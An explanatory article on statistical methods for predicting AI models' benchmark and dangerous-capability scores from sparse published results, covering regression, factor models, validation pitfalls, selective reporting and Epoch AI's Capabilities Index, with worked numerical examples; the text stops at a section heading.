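# Predicting frontier AI capabilities and harms from few benchmark results: simple and flexible statistical models compared

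## The prediction problem and the tools it uses

Benchmark prediction uses statistics to estimate how an artificial intelligence (AI) model would score on tests that nobody has yet run on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and its result is usually a percentage. Developers publish results for many benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, counted 40 language benchmarks in the release of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 43 benchmarks in that of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Such evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, and developers repeat them many times while training a model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so existing results can help predict the missing ones.

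Suppose a new model has five published scores: on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), Codeforces (a competitive programming rating) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). An evaluator at a government institute has a small budget and must choose which other tests to run. She must also decide whether a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, is urgent.

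Companies and governments partly rely on tests of this kind when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers run light automated tests at set points in a model's life and use the results to decide whether to assess it more deeply. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for the deeper assessment of most risks. Developers may skip independent external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that counts as safe. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on light-weight benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities. Developers must have run those benchmarks, so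 predicted scores cannot replace the tests, though they can help developers decide what to test first.

The evaluator's information fits into a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. The numbers in this example are invented, and a dash marks a test that nobody has run.

| | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cyberattack exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 32 | 35 | 8 |
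| Model B | 60 | 46 | – | 15 |
| Model C | 80 | 72 | 66 | – |
| New model | 70 | – | 55 | – |

Models A, B and C are the source models, whose results are used to fit the predictor, the statistical model that estimates a missing result. The new model is the target model. A reader can guess from the first two columns that its mathematics score lies between 46 and 72. Its cyberattack score is much harder to guess because that column has only two results, both from models that are weaker at science than the new one. Real matrices have even more gaps. After dropping models and benchmarks with few results, Zeng and Papailiopoulos had public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

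### Three prediction tasks

Filling the blank cells in the table means predicting a model's score on a whole benchmark from its scores on others. A predictor's inputs are called features, here the scores the model already has, and the quantity it predicts is called the target. Developers report different selections of benchmarks, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos let any subset of a model's scores serve as features and treat the rest as targets. Facts about training can also serve as features. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) estimated benchmark scores from a measure of each model's training computation, derived from the model's size and the amount of its training data.

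A separate task is to predict a benchmark's score from a core set, a small subset of its questions. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, set it out in two stages. Take a benchmark of N questions, and let s(m, q) be the score of model m on question q. The full score is the average over all questions:

S(m) = [s(m, q₁) + … + s(m, q_N)] / N

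The evaluator chooses n of the N questions and fits a function that turns a model's n results into an estimate of its full score, S(m). For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, she might run the new model on 50. To choose the 50 well and fit the function, she needs the answers of perhaps 30 source models to all 1,000 questions, whereas prediction across benchmarks requires only their final percentages. Bowyer and colleagues look for questions whose results are highly informative about the full score and overlap little with one another.

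Even a well-estimated average doesn't show whether a model will solve a particular problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that this figure hardly distinguishes easy items from hard ones. They therefore predict success on each task from its features, mainly ratings on 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics. In one classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the solver must say where Sally will look. This puzzle might rate 4 for reasoning about other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

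A model's ability is measured on the same scales, as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) meets a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model is likely to fail, because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is 2. Task ratings can also help with core sets. *Scales++* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratings to choose which questions to run, so it doesn't need earlier models' answers.

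### Capabilities and harms

All the targets described so far are capabilities, meaning things a model can do when asked and set up well. This includes the cyberattack column, where a high score shows an ability that an attacker could use but does not measure actual attacks or damage.

Whether a model's abilities lead to harm depends partly on its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. The European Commission's chapter lists propensities, such as lawlessness or a tendency to deceive, separately from capabilities as sources of risk. A model's capabilities don't always predict its propensities. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' propensity for unsafe behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and found the two largely unconnected. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a top rating and one of the highest propensity scores, while Claude 4 Sonnet also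 had a very high rating but a much lower propensity than most models rated above it.

Harm involves people as well as models, so one measurable stand-in for it is uplift, the increase in what a person can do toward a harmful end when given an AI system. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as people's performance with the system divided by their performance without it. If novices complete 10% of a test exercise unaided and 30% with the model, the uplift is 3. This still does not measure harm directly, because researchers must, for ethical and security reasons, replace the dangerous task with harmless exercises. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from public benchmark scores, but they have not fitted such a predictor, and the experiments that would supply its data can take months. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research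 Centre (JRC) suggest combining capability thresholds with separate safety benchmarks when assessing potential harms, which fits the evidence that neither measurement can replace the other.

### The statistical tools

Linear regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the features:

ŷ = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

Here ŷ is the predicted score, each x is a feature, and each w is a coefficient. A coefficient is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one point and the others stay fixed. Fitting finds the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors on the source models. In the example table, fitting mathematics to science on models A, B and C gives ŷ = −10 + 1.0 × science, so the predicted mathematics score for the new model is 60.

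With many features and few source models, ordinary regression bends its coefficients to fit accidents in the data. If the features outnumber the source models, as often happens with core sets, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit equally well. Ridge regression deals with this by adding a penalty on large coefficients, and minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

A larger λ pulls the coefficients closer to zero and the predictions closer to the average. In the example, λ = 200 lowers the slope from 1.0 to 0.8 and the prediction from 60 to 58. Bowyer and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They split the source models into groups, predict each group from the others, and keep the λ that gives the smallest errors.

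Percentages create a difficulty of their own, because they stop at 0 and 100. A straight line can run past either end, and a gain from 95 to 99 removes four fifths of a model's remaining mistakes while a gain from 50 to 54 removes less than a tenth. The logit transform stretches the scale near its ends:

logit(s) = log(s / (100 − s))

On the logit scale, a score of 50% becomes 0, 95% becomes about 2.9, and 99% becomes about 4.6. The predictor works on these transformed scores and then converts its predictions back to percentages. A straight line on the logit scale becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, on the percentage scale.

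Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses many columns into a few numbers per model. After subtracting each benchmark's average from its column, it computes for each model

z = v₁x₁ + … + v_Bx_B

for B benchmarks. The squares of the weights v add up to 1, and the procedure chooses the weights that make z differ as much as possible from model to model. A second component captures as much as possible of the variation that remains, and so on. For the science and mathematics columns of models A, B and C, the two weights come out nearly equal, and the first component alone accounts for about 99% of the variation. When all benchmarks carry weights of the same sign, that first number can serve as a general capability factor, a single figure for how strong the model is. PCA in this form requires a table without gaps. On the complete blocks they could find in their matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos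 needed only two components to account for more than 90% of the variation.

A decision tree makes no assumption of a straight line. It sorts models into groups through yes-or-no splits on the features, for instance science above 50 or not, then coding above 60 or not. The fitting procedure looks for the splits that most reduce the error, and every model in a group receives the same prediction:

ŷ = average target score of the source models in that group

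A single tree can change a lot when a few data points change, so a random forest averages T trees, ŷ = (ŷ₁ + … + ŷ_T) / T. Each tree is fitted to a random resample of the data, and each split is chosen from a random selection of features. Each prediction is an average of scores that source models obtained, so this kind of forest cannot predict a score above the highest of them. When the outcome is success or failure on a single task, the average is the predicted probability of success.

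A neural network passes weighted sums of the features through a simple nonlinear function and then takes a weighted sum of the results. With one hidden layer of H units, it computes

ŷ = c₀ + c₁g(u₁) + … + c_Hg(u_H)

where each u is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and g(u) is commonly u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. Enough units can approximate almost any smooth relation, which is useful only if the data suffice to tell the true relation from all the others. A network that takes five scores and returns one, with the 32 hidden units of a baseline that Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried, has 225 fitted numbers. Linear regression on the same five scores has six. Epoch AI favoured curves with few fitted numbers because it had only tens of data points per task.

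Simple predictors, such as ridge regression and sigmoid curves, have few fitted parameters and a fixed shape. Flexible predictors, such as random forests and neural networks, can take many shapes. They also include language models fine-tuned to estimate, from a question's text, the chance that another model will answer it correctly.

### How to test a predictor

A predictor's errors on the data used to fit it make it look more accurate than it is. In the example, the regression line gives model B a mathematics score of 50, an error of 4 points. If the evaluator hides B's score and draws the line through A and C alone, the prediction is 52 and the error is 6. In a holdout test, the evaluator hides some known results, fits the predictor to the rest and scores its predictions of the hidden ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid a random half of each model's scores and repeated the test with different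 random splits.

A random holdout mostly tests interpolation, which is prediction for models like the source models. Extrapolation is prediction for models outside their range, usually stronger ones. In the example, estimating the new model's mathematics score from its science score is interpolation, because its science score of 70 lies between model A's 40 and model C's 80. Estimating its cyberattack score is extrapolation, because only models A and B have taken that test, and their science scores are 40 and 60. A straight line through their results predicts 18.5, a random forest can predict at most 15, and the table has no data to show which is closer to the truth.

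A backtest simulates extrapolation using past data. The analyst fits the predictor on earlier or weaker models and scores it on later or stronger ones whose results are already known. Epoch AI fitted curves to models trained with less compute and held out those trained with more. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of each of 27 models using only models released before it and one, five or ten of its own scores. Extrapolation is also a concern for core sets. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using theirs on models much better or worse than the source models, because such models may pass or fail every question in the set.

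Researchers can also apply predictors to unfamiliar tests instead of unfamiliar models. Zhou and colleagues withheld whole tasks, and then whole benchmarks, from the data for a given model and predicted the model's successes on them. Because this is extrapolation across tests, a good result does not show that the predictor would work for a stronger model.

The simplest measure of error for predicted scores is the absolute error |ŷ − y|, the difference in points between the predicted and actual scores. The mean absolute error averages this over all predictions, and the median absolute error takes the middle value. Errors of 2, 3 and 19 points have a mean of 8 and a median of 3. The median describes a typical error but doesn't reflect the large one, which may be the one that matters to someone looking for dangerous abilities. Variation in the measured scores also limits how small these errors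 can get. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test with identical prompts can move a score by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the software that administers it can move the score by more than 5.

R squared compares the predictor with the crude alternative of guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances of the true scores from their average)

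R² equals 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average score, and less than 0 for worse ones. It depends heavily on how much the models' true scores differ. If predictions for three models are each off by 4 points, R² is 0.94 when the true scores are 30, 50 and 70, but −5 when they are 48, 50 and 52. A high R² on a collection that mixes very weak and very strong models is therefore little evidence that the predictions can tell the leading models apart.

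Rank correlation ignores the size of the errors and looks at order. Kendall's version counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs)

A Kendall rank correlation of 0.8 means that one pair of models in ten is ranked in the wrong order. Spearman's rank correlation is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and true rankings. Both suit an evaluator who wants to test the most capable models first, but not one who needs to know whether a score crosses a fixed threshold, because a predictor that overestimates every score by 20 points still ranks the models perfectly.

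For success or failure on single tasks, the usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals a probability:

AUROC = P(a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure)

with ties counting half. Suppose that a model solved three tasks with predicted chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and failed two with 0.5 and 0.2. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, five are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Giving every task the model's average success rate yields 0.5, which means no discrimination at all. Because AUROC depends only on order, Zhou and colleagues also report calibration error, which measures whether tasks with a predicted chance of 70% do succeed about 70% of the time.

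The evaluator with five scores needs to know which predictors are accurate for models like those already measured, and which of them remain accurate when the new model is stronger than all of those. She may also want an explanation, such as which of the five scores indicates a dangerous ability. An accurate predictor does not guarantee a correct explanation, because very different coefficients can produce almost the same predictions, so which predictors' explanations she can trust is a separate question.

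## What few and unrepresentative results do to a fitted predictor

A predictor carries over the gaps and biases of the results it is fitted to, and public benchmark results are a small and uneven sample. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for example, assembled a matrix of scores for their predictor, BenchPress. They started from a few prominent models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and collected scores from the developers' announcements and technical documents. They did the same for every other model mentioned in those sources, then filled some gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 the matrix covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells (7.6%) had a score.

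To get a denser table, they merged near-duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left the matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, 23.3% full, with an average of 31 scores per model. By late August 2026 the raw collection had grown to 283 models and 712 benchmarks, but the same filter left a table only 15.0% full, because the number of benchmarks in it had nearly doubled while the average number of scores per model had risen only to 38.

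A predictor looks more accurate when models and benchmarks with few results are cut. BenchPress had a median error of 4.92 points on hidden scores without the cut and 4.63 with it. A stricter cut, which left 53 models and 53 benchmarks, lowered the error to 3.83. Each figure covers only the scores left after its own cut, so part of the improvement comes from discarding thinly tested models and benchmarks, which are harder to predict. Such cuts would remove a new test of dangerous abilities with three published results.

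Mathematics, coding and agentic tasks (multi-step work with software tools) account for 70 of the 133 benchmarks. Few of the 133 measure dangerous abilities. One that does is CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Five of the 13 developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek) made 63 of the 84 models. The available scores are concentrated among popular models on popular benchmarks, and newer models often have scores on different benchmarks from older ones. Standard mathematical guarantees for filling in a matrix assume that every cell is equally likely to be observed, so they don't apply to this matrix of scores.

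Scores in the same column can also come from different test conditions, such as different prompts, tools or amounts of reasoning. The released data, *benchpress score matrix*, include notes on these conditions. According to the note on one entry for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the model discards all its earlier context rather than keeping five turns. When sources disagree about a score, Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the developer's announcement first and leaderboards last. Their paper puts the share of scores from developers' own materials at about half in one place and about four in five in another, so the share is uncertain.

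### Too many features for too few models

An evaluator with a small table may be tempted to use every available score as a feature. The cost of doing so has an exact formula in a simple case. Suppose that the features follow a normal distribution, the true relation is linear, and an analyst fits p coefficients, with no constant term, to n source models by ordinary least squares. The expected squared error on a new model of the same kind is

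E = s² × [1 + p / (n − p − 1)]

Here s² is the variance that would remain even if the analyst knew the true coefficients. The fraction accounts for the extra error from estimating them. Noise in the source models' results makes every coefficient slightly wrong, and these errors add up in a new prediction. As p approaches n, some combinations of features hardly vary among the source models, and the coefficients for those combinations can be very wrong.

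For 20 source models, the errors are as follows.

| Features | Squared error on the source models | Squared error on new models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 s² | 1.12 s² |
| 10 | 0.50 s² | 2.11 s² |
| 15 | 0.25 s² | 4.75 s² |

Adding features improves the fit on the source models but makes predictions worse unless the features lower s² enough to compensate. Going from 2 features to 10 improves predictions only if the extra eight cut s² by more than 47%, which is a large reduction to expect from benchmarks whose scores mostly rise and fall together.

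Public data often has far fewer than twenty complete rows, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two benchmarks often have only 5 to 12 models in common. With eight models, the formula gives 1.17 s² for one feature and 3.5 s² for five. For this reason, one of the methods they tried fits a separate one-feature regression for each related benchmark and averages the predictions, instead of fitting all the coefficients together.

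More results for the target benchmark help too. In a controlled test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave BenchPress 5, 10, 15 or 20 models' scores on the target benchmark and predicted the same ten hidden scores each time. The interval meant to contain 80% of true results was typically 32 points wide with five scores and 23 points wide with 20. The median error fell by only about one point, from 5.8 to 4.7, so the main gain was in ruling out large errors.

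Ridge regression reduces the random error in the slope, but its penalty adds bias, an error in a consistent direction that doesn't average out. If the true slope is 1.0, the slope of 0.8 from the earlier ridge example makes predictions on average 4 points too low for a model whose science score is 20 points above average, and 8 points too low for one 40 points above. The bias is largest for the strongest models, which are often the ones evaluators worry about. The penalty also reduces the random error in the slope by a fifth, but it lowers the expected squared error only if mathematics scores scatter around the line by more than about 9 points.

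A fixed shape works similarly, because a curve with three or four fitted numbers has few ways to follow noise. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared a sigmoid with a spline, a more flexible curve built from joined pieces. They used data from a public leaderboard for models that anyone can download. Each curve estimated the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation would not exceed. They fitted the curves to one period's models and checked them on the next period's. The share of later models under the curve differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points for the sigmoid, 2.4 for the spline and 3.6 for a constant that ignored computation. The sigmoid and spline were about equally accurate on the models used for fitting. The sigmoid's advantage on later models is tiny, but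 the spline's extra flexibility brought no benefit there. The spline could be more accurate if the true relation had a bend that no sigmoid can follow.

### Related models are not independent evidence

The formula above treats each source model as a separate piece of evidence. Many models share a base model, training data or methods, and such a family tends to share its peculiarities. If one member is unusually good at coding for its general level, its siblings probably are too. For n models in equal families of m, with a correlation of r between members of a family, the effective number of independent models is

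n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Forty models in eight families of five, with a within-family correlation of 0.6, are therefore equivalent to about 12 unrelated models (40 / 3.4). Margins of error are about 1.8 times as wide as they would be for 40 unrelated models. Doubling every family to ten members raises the effective number only from 11.8 to 12.5, whereas adding eight new families of five raises it to 23.5. The formula is exact for estimating an average. For a regression, 12 is a rough guide, because r should be the within-family correlation in the part of the scores that the features don't explain, and the reduction in the effective number also depends on how similar the features are within a family.

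Family resemblance also makes random holdouts overstate accuracy. If an analyst hides ten of those 40 models at random, almost every hidden model still has a sibling among the source models. A predictor flexible enough to recognise the family can use the siblings' scores to improve its prediction for the hidden model. With three siblings visible and a correlation of 0.6, this could remove about half of the variance that the features leave unexplained. The first model of a new family has no siblings, so the analyst has to hold out whole families at a time to measure accuracy for such a model.

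Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how well BenchPress predicts a model's scores without data from related models. Its errors grew significantly when they removed all models whose scores correlated at 0.95 or more with the target model's. Removing all models from the same developer did not increase the errors significantly at their strict threshold of p < 0.01, although one of the two error measures came close (p = 0.011). A model's developer is an imperfect guide to its family. The matrix lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B under DeepSeek, but DeepSeek built it on a Llama model from Meta.

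Backtests hold out later releases instead of families. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the newest 17 models together and predicted each one from the older models and two thirds of its own scores. A two-factor predictor was still the most accurate on the logit scale, so the preference for two factors doesn't depend on having recent, related models in the data. In another test, they predicted the newest third of models from three known scores each. The predictions were better when the predictor was fitted to the middle third of models by release date than to the oldest third. Zhang and colleagues found that boundary curves fitted to older models also fit newer models well on four of six benchmarks. On difficult mathematics problems, however, newer models exceeded the curve more often than intended, which means it was too low.

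Using only models released before a cutoff date does not exclude close relatives of the model being predicted. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted 27 models from earlier releases only, but one of the 27 was GPT-5.1, and the earlier releases included GPT-5. Their scoring also understated the error, because it counted the scores revealed to the predictor as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta, for example, has 21 scores in the matrix. When ten are revealed, ten of the 21 errors are zero by definition, so the median is the smallest of the eleven real errors, provided that every hidden score received a prediction. The reported median of 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta therefore does not indicate the typical error.

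### A narrow range of ability

Two benchmarks can be closely related across all models and only loosely related among the best ones. Selecting models by their score on one benchmark reduces the spread of that score but leaves the scatter around the regression line as it was. If the correlation over all models is ρ and selection shrinks the standard deviation of the selected benchmark to a fraction u of its former value, the correlation among the selected models is

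ρ′ = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

The formula assumes a straight-line relation with even scatter. For ρ = 0.9 and u = 0.3, it gives 0.53.

Suppose that science and mathematics scores both have a standard deviation of 20 points over all models. With a correlation of 0.9, mathematics scores scatter around the regression line with a standard deviation of about 8.7 points. Among frontier models, science scores might have a standard deviation of only 6 points. They then account for a standard deviation of about 5.4 points in mathematics scores, which is less than the scatter. The predictor's errors in points are no larger than before, but its R² drops from 0.81 to 0.28, and it will often put two leading models in the wrong order. The correlation can therefore be low among frontier models even if it is high over the full range of models. That range is very wide in the BenchPress matrix, where known model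 sizes run from 1 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters.

Mixed test conditions do more damage in a narrow range. Random error in a feature flattens the fitted slope by the factor

(variance of true scores) / (variance of true scores + variance of the error)

If inconsistent settings add an error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the fitted slope is 94% of its true value when the true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, but only 59% when their standard deviation is 6.

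Small samples can hide this weakening. In the BenchPress matrix, GDPval (professional tasks) and WideSearch (gathering information from the web) have a correlation of 0.99, but it is computed from only five models, all at the frontier, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against reading it as a meaningful relation. If two benchmarks were unrelated and their scores normally distributed, five models drawn at random would still produce a correlation beyond ±0.85 about 7% of the time. An analyst who searches for the best predictor of a target among 100 benchmarks unrelated to it should expect about seven to exceed ±0.85 by chance.

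### Which scores get published

Developers choose which results to release and are more likely to announce favourable ones. Suppose that, for models with certain features, scores on a benchmark average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and that developers publish only those above 50. The published scores average 58 and the unpublished ones 42, so a predictor fitted to the published scores will be about 16 points too high for the unpublished ones. A holdout test cannot detect this problem, because the analyst can only hold out published scores. Real selection is less extreme. For tests of dangerous abilities, it could even favour low scores, since a high score may invite scrutiny.

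Selection can affect independent leaderboards too. Singh and colleagues found that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena (cited in Kearns, 2025, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*).

Reporting the best of several settings is a milder form of selection. If five settings are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of the five will average 2.3 points above the true score. Some gaps between reported and repeated results are much larger. In October 2024, the developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond, but Epoch AI obtained an average of 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. Differences in prompts and settings can produce a gap this large, so neither measurement was necessarily careless. Under the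 BenchPress rules, a figure from the developer's announcement would replace Epoch's.

Training can also raise a score more than the underlying ability. One cause is contamination, where the training data contain the test questions or close copies. To check for this, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions and tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The benchmarks included three versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. Such a check can find copied questions, but practice on similar tasks can still raise scores. A model trained on many command-line tasks may improve on Terminal-Bench without improving as much elsewhere, and a predictor that uses its Terminal-Bench score will then overestimate its other results.

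In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) found signs of both kinds of exposure in GPT-3 and other models of that period. After controlling for difficulty, they found that the models did better on datasets released before their training data was collected than on later ones. On classification tasks they could not have seen, the models rarely did significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. Today's models are far more capable, so that last result no longer describes them. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

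Exposure that raises every model's score by the same amount does little harm to a predictor, because the fitted constant accounts for it. Predictions are less reliable when the target model has had more or less exposure than the source models. In the invented example, the predicted mathematics score was the science score minus 10. If familiar questions raised the new model's science score from 60 to 70, its predicted mathematics score would rise from 50 to 60 even though its mathematical ability had not changed.

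### How Epoch AI prepares its data

Adjusting scores before fitting can reduce some of these distortions. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from 59 benchmarks into one measure of general ability and covers 264 models. Under the index's published rules, Epoch rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. With four options, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / (100 − 25), or 60%.

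Epoch also corrects for known faults in the questions by rescaling scores so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, had errors in 43% of the problems in its first three tiers. The highest attainable score on those tiers is therefore 57%, and a raw score of 30% becomes 53%. The correction assumes that models earn nothing on faulty questions, so it overestimates a model that happens to match some wrong answers in the key. If a model has results on both the original and the corrected version, Epoch uses only the corrected one.

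When a model has several scores on one benchmark, from different amounts of reasoning or different hosting services, Epoch uses the highest to capture the upper end of what the model can do. Someone assessing dangerous abilities would usually want the same, but a model tested under more settings has more chances of a lucky high score. Epoch combines results only for models with the same name and release date, so a later version's scores don't count toward an earlier one. It leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark scores, whose estimates would be too uncertain, and models released before 2023, for which data are sparse.

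Epoch also groups its benchmarks by where their scores come from. It runs 13 itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, is in the developer-reported group, so an evaluator interested in cyberattacks can see that its scores may be optimistic or selective. None of these preparation rules adjusts for families of related models or for results that developers never published.

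## Simple predictors: one or two capability factors

Because benchmark scores tend to rise together, a predictor can summarize each model in one or two numbers, called factors, and estimate its missing scores from them. Factors can't be observed directly, so the fitting procedure infers them from the scores. This approach fits far fewer parameters than a regression with a coefficient for every known score, so it works better when data is available for only a few models.

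### Pooling model families

A conventional scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its training. For benchmark percentages, a common form is

logit(score) = a + b × log(C)

where C is the compute. Data and training methods differ between families of models, so each family needs its own a and b, and a family usually has only three to five sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to pool the families. They assume that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, but that equal capabilities lead to equal scores in every family. For a model m in family f, this gives two equations:

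S(m) = θ_f × log(C(m)) + ν_f

logit(target score of m) = α + β₁S₁(m) + … + β_K S_K(m)

S(m) is a short list of K capability numbers. The values θ_f and ν_f describe the family's efficiency, while α and the β weights are the same for all families.

Suppose that a single number, S, describes a model's capability, and that S rises by 1 in two invented model families whenever compute grows tenfold. With 10²³ operations, family A reaches S = 2 and family B reaches S = 1, so B needs ten times as much compute to match A. If the target score follows logit(score) = −3 + 1.5S, the model from A should score 50% and the one from B 18%. Any other model with S = 2 should also score 50%, even if its developer has never disclosed its compute.

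The method works for such a model because S comes from benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 openly available base models from 21 families on benchmarks including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Ruan and colleagues then used the components to predict harder targets. Judging by the fitted weights, programming ability mattered most for tests of models acting as agents.

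This procedure needs nearly every model's score on every standard benchmark. Less than 1% of the scores were missing from their table, partly because they ran missing tests themselves. Public score matrices for frontier models are mostly empty, so fitting factors to them requires a method that can work from the known scores alone.

### One ability per model, one difficulty per benchmark

The method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model one number for ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe it as stitching benchmarks together, because it can compare two models that have no test in common. The expected score, as a fraction between 0 and 1, is

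score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here C_m is the ability of model m (C no longer stands for compute), D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. σ is the sigmoid, the inverse of the logit transform. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means scores climb from low to high over a narrow range of ability, as they would if all the questions were about equally hard.

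Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They minimized the squared errors plus a small penalty on large values. The scores alone don't determine the scale, since adding 10 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all while halving the slopes. They therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which left 253 numbers to fit.

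The published index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also comes from a newer, Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that each benchmark has its own amount of noise, which shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. For example, if a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points when the expected score is 50%, the standard deviation is 6 points when the expected score is 10%.

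### A prediction worked by hand

Epoch's documentation gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Suppose a new model scores 50% on WeirdML and 30% on ARC-AGI.

Each score implies an ability of its own. Turning the formula round gives

C = D + log(s / (1 − s)) / α

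The WeirdML result implies an ability of 145.4 + 0 / 0.08 = 145.4. The ARC-AGI result implies 145.4 − 0.847 / 0.21, or about 141.4. No single ability fits both scores exactly, so the evaluator looks for the one that minimizes the sum of squared errors.

| Trial ability | Predicted WeirdML (actual 50) | Predicted ARC-AGI (actual 30) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 141 | 41.3 | 28.4 | 78 |
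| 142 | 43.2 | 32.9 | 54 |
| 143 | 45.2 | 37.7 | 82 |

Trying values between these puts the minimum very close to 142. The estimate is nearer to the ARC-AGI value because ARC-AGI scores rise more steeply with ability. Around a score of 50%, one index point corresponds to about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 2 on WeirdML, so an error of 10 percentage points would shift the implied ability by 2 index points on ARC-AGI and 5 on WeirdML.

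The third benchmark is a mock version of AIME, the mathematics competition. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists index values and scores for more than 80 models on this test. They come from an earlier fit with the same two anchor models. A sigmoid through those points has a difficulty of about 137.5 and a slope of about 0.27, so the predicted score is

σ(0.27 × (142 − 137.5)) = σ(1.215) = 0.77

or 77%. From the WeirdML score alone, the prediction would have been 89%, and from the ARC-AGI score alone 74%. In the list, GPT-5 mini at its medium reasoning setting has an index value of 141.96 and a mock AIME score of 78%. That agreement isn't an independent check, because the score helped to determine both the index value and the curve.

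The same list shows how inaccurate predictions from a single number can be. Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini and an early version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, in particular settings, all have index values of about 138.6. The curve predicts 57% for each of them, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% respectively.

Epoch AI uses a similar two-step calculation for its indices of narrower fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch takes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes from the general fit, then re-estimates each model's ability from its scores in that field. For the cyber index, it first fits the general and cyber benchmarks together.

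### How well one factor predicts

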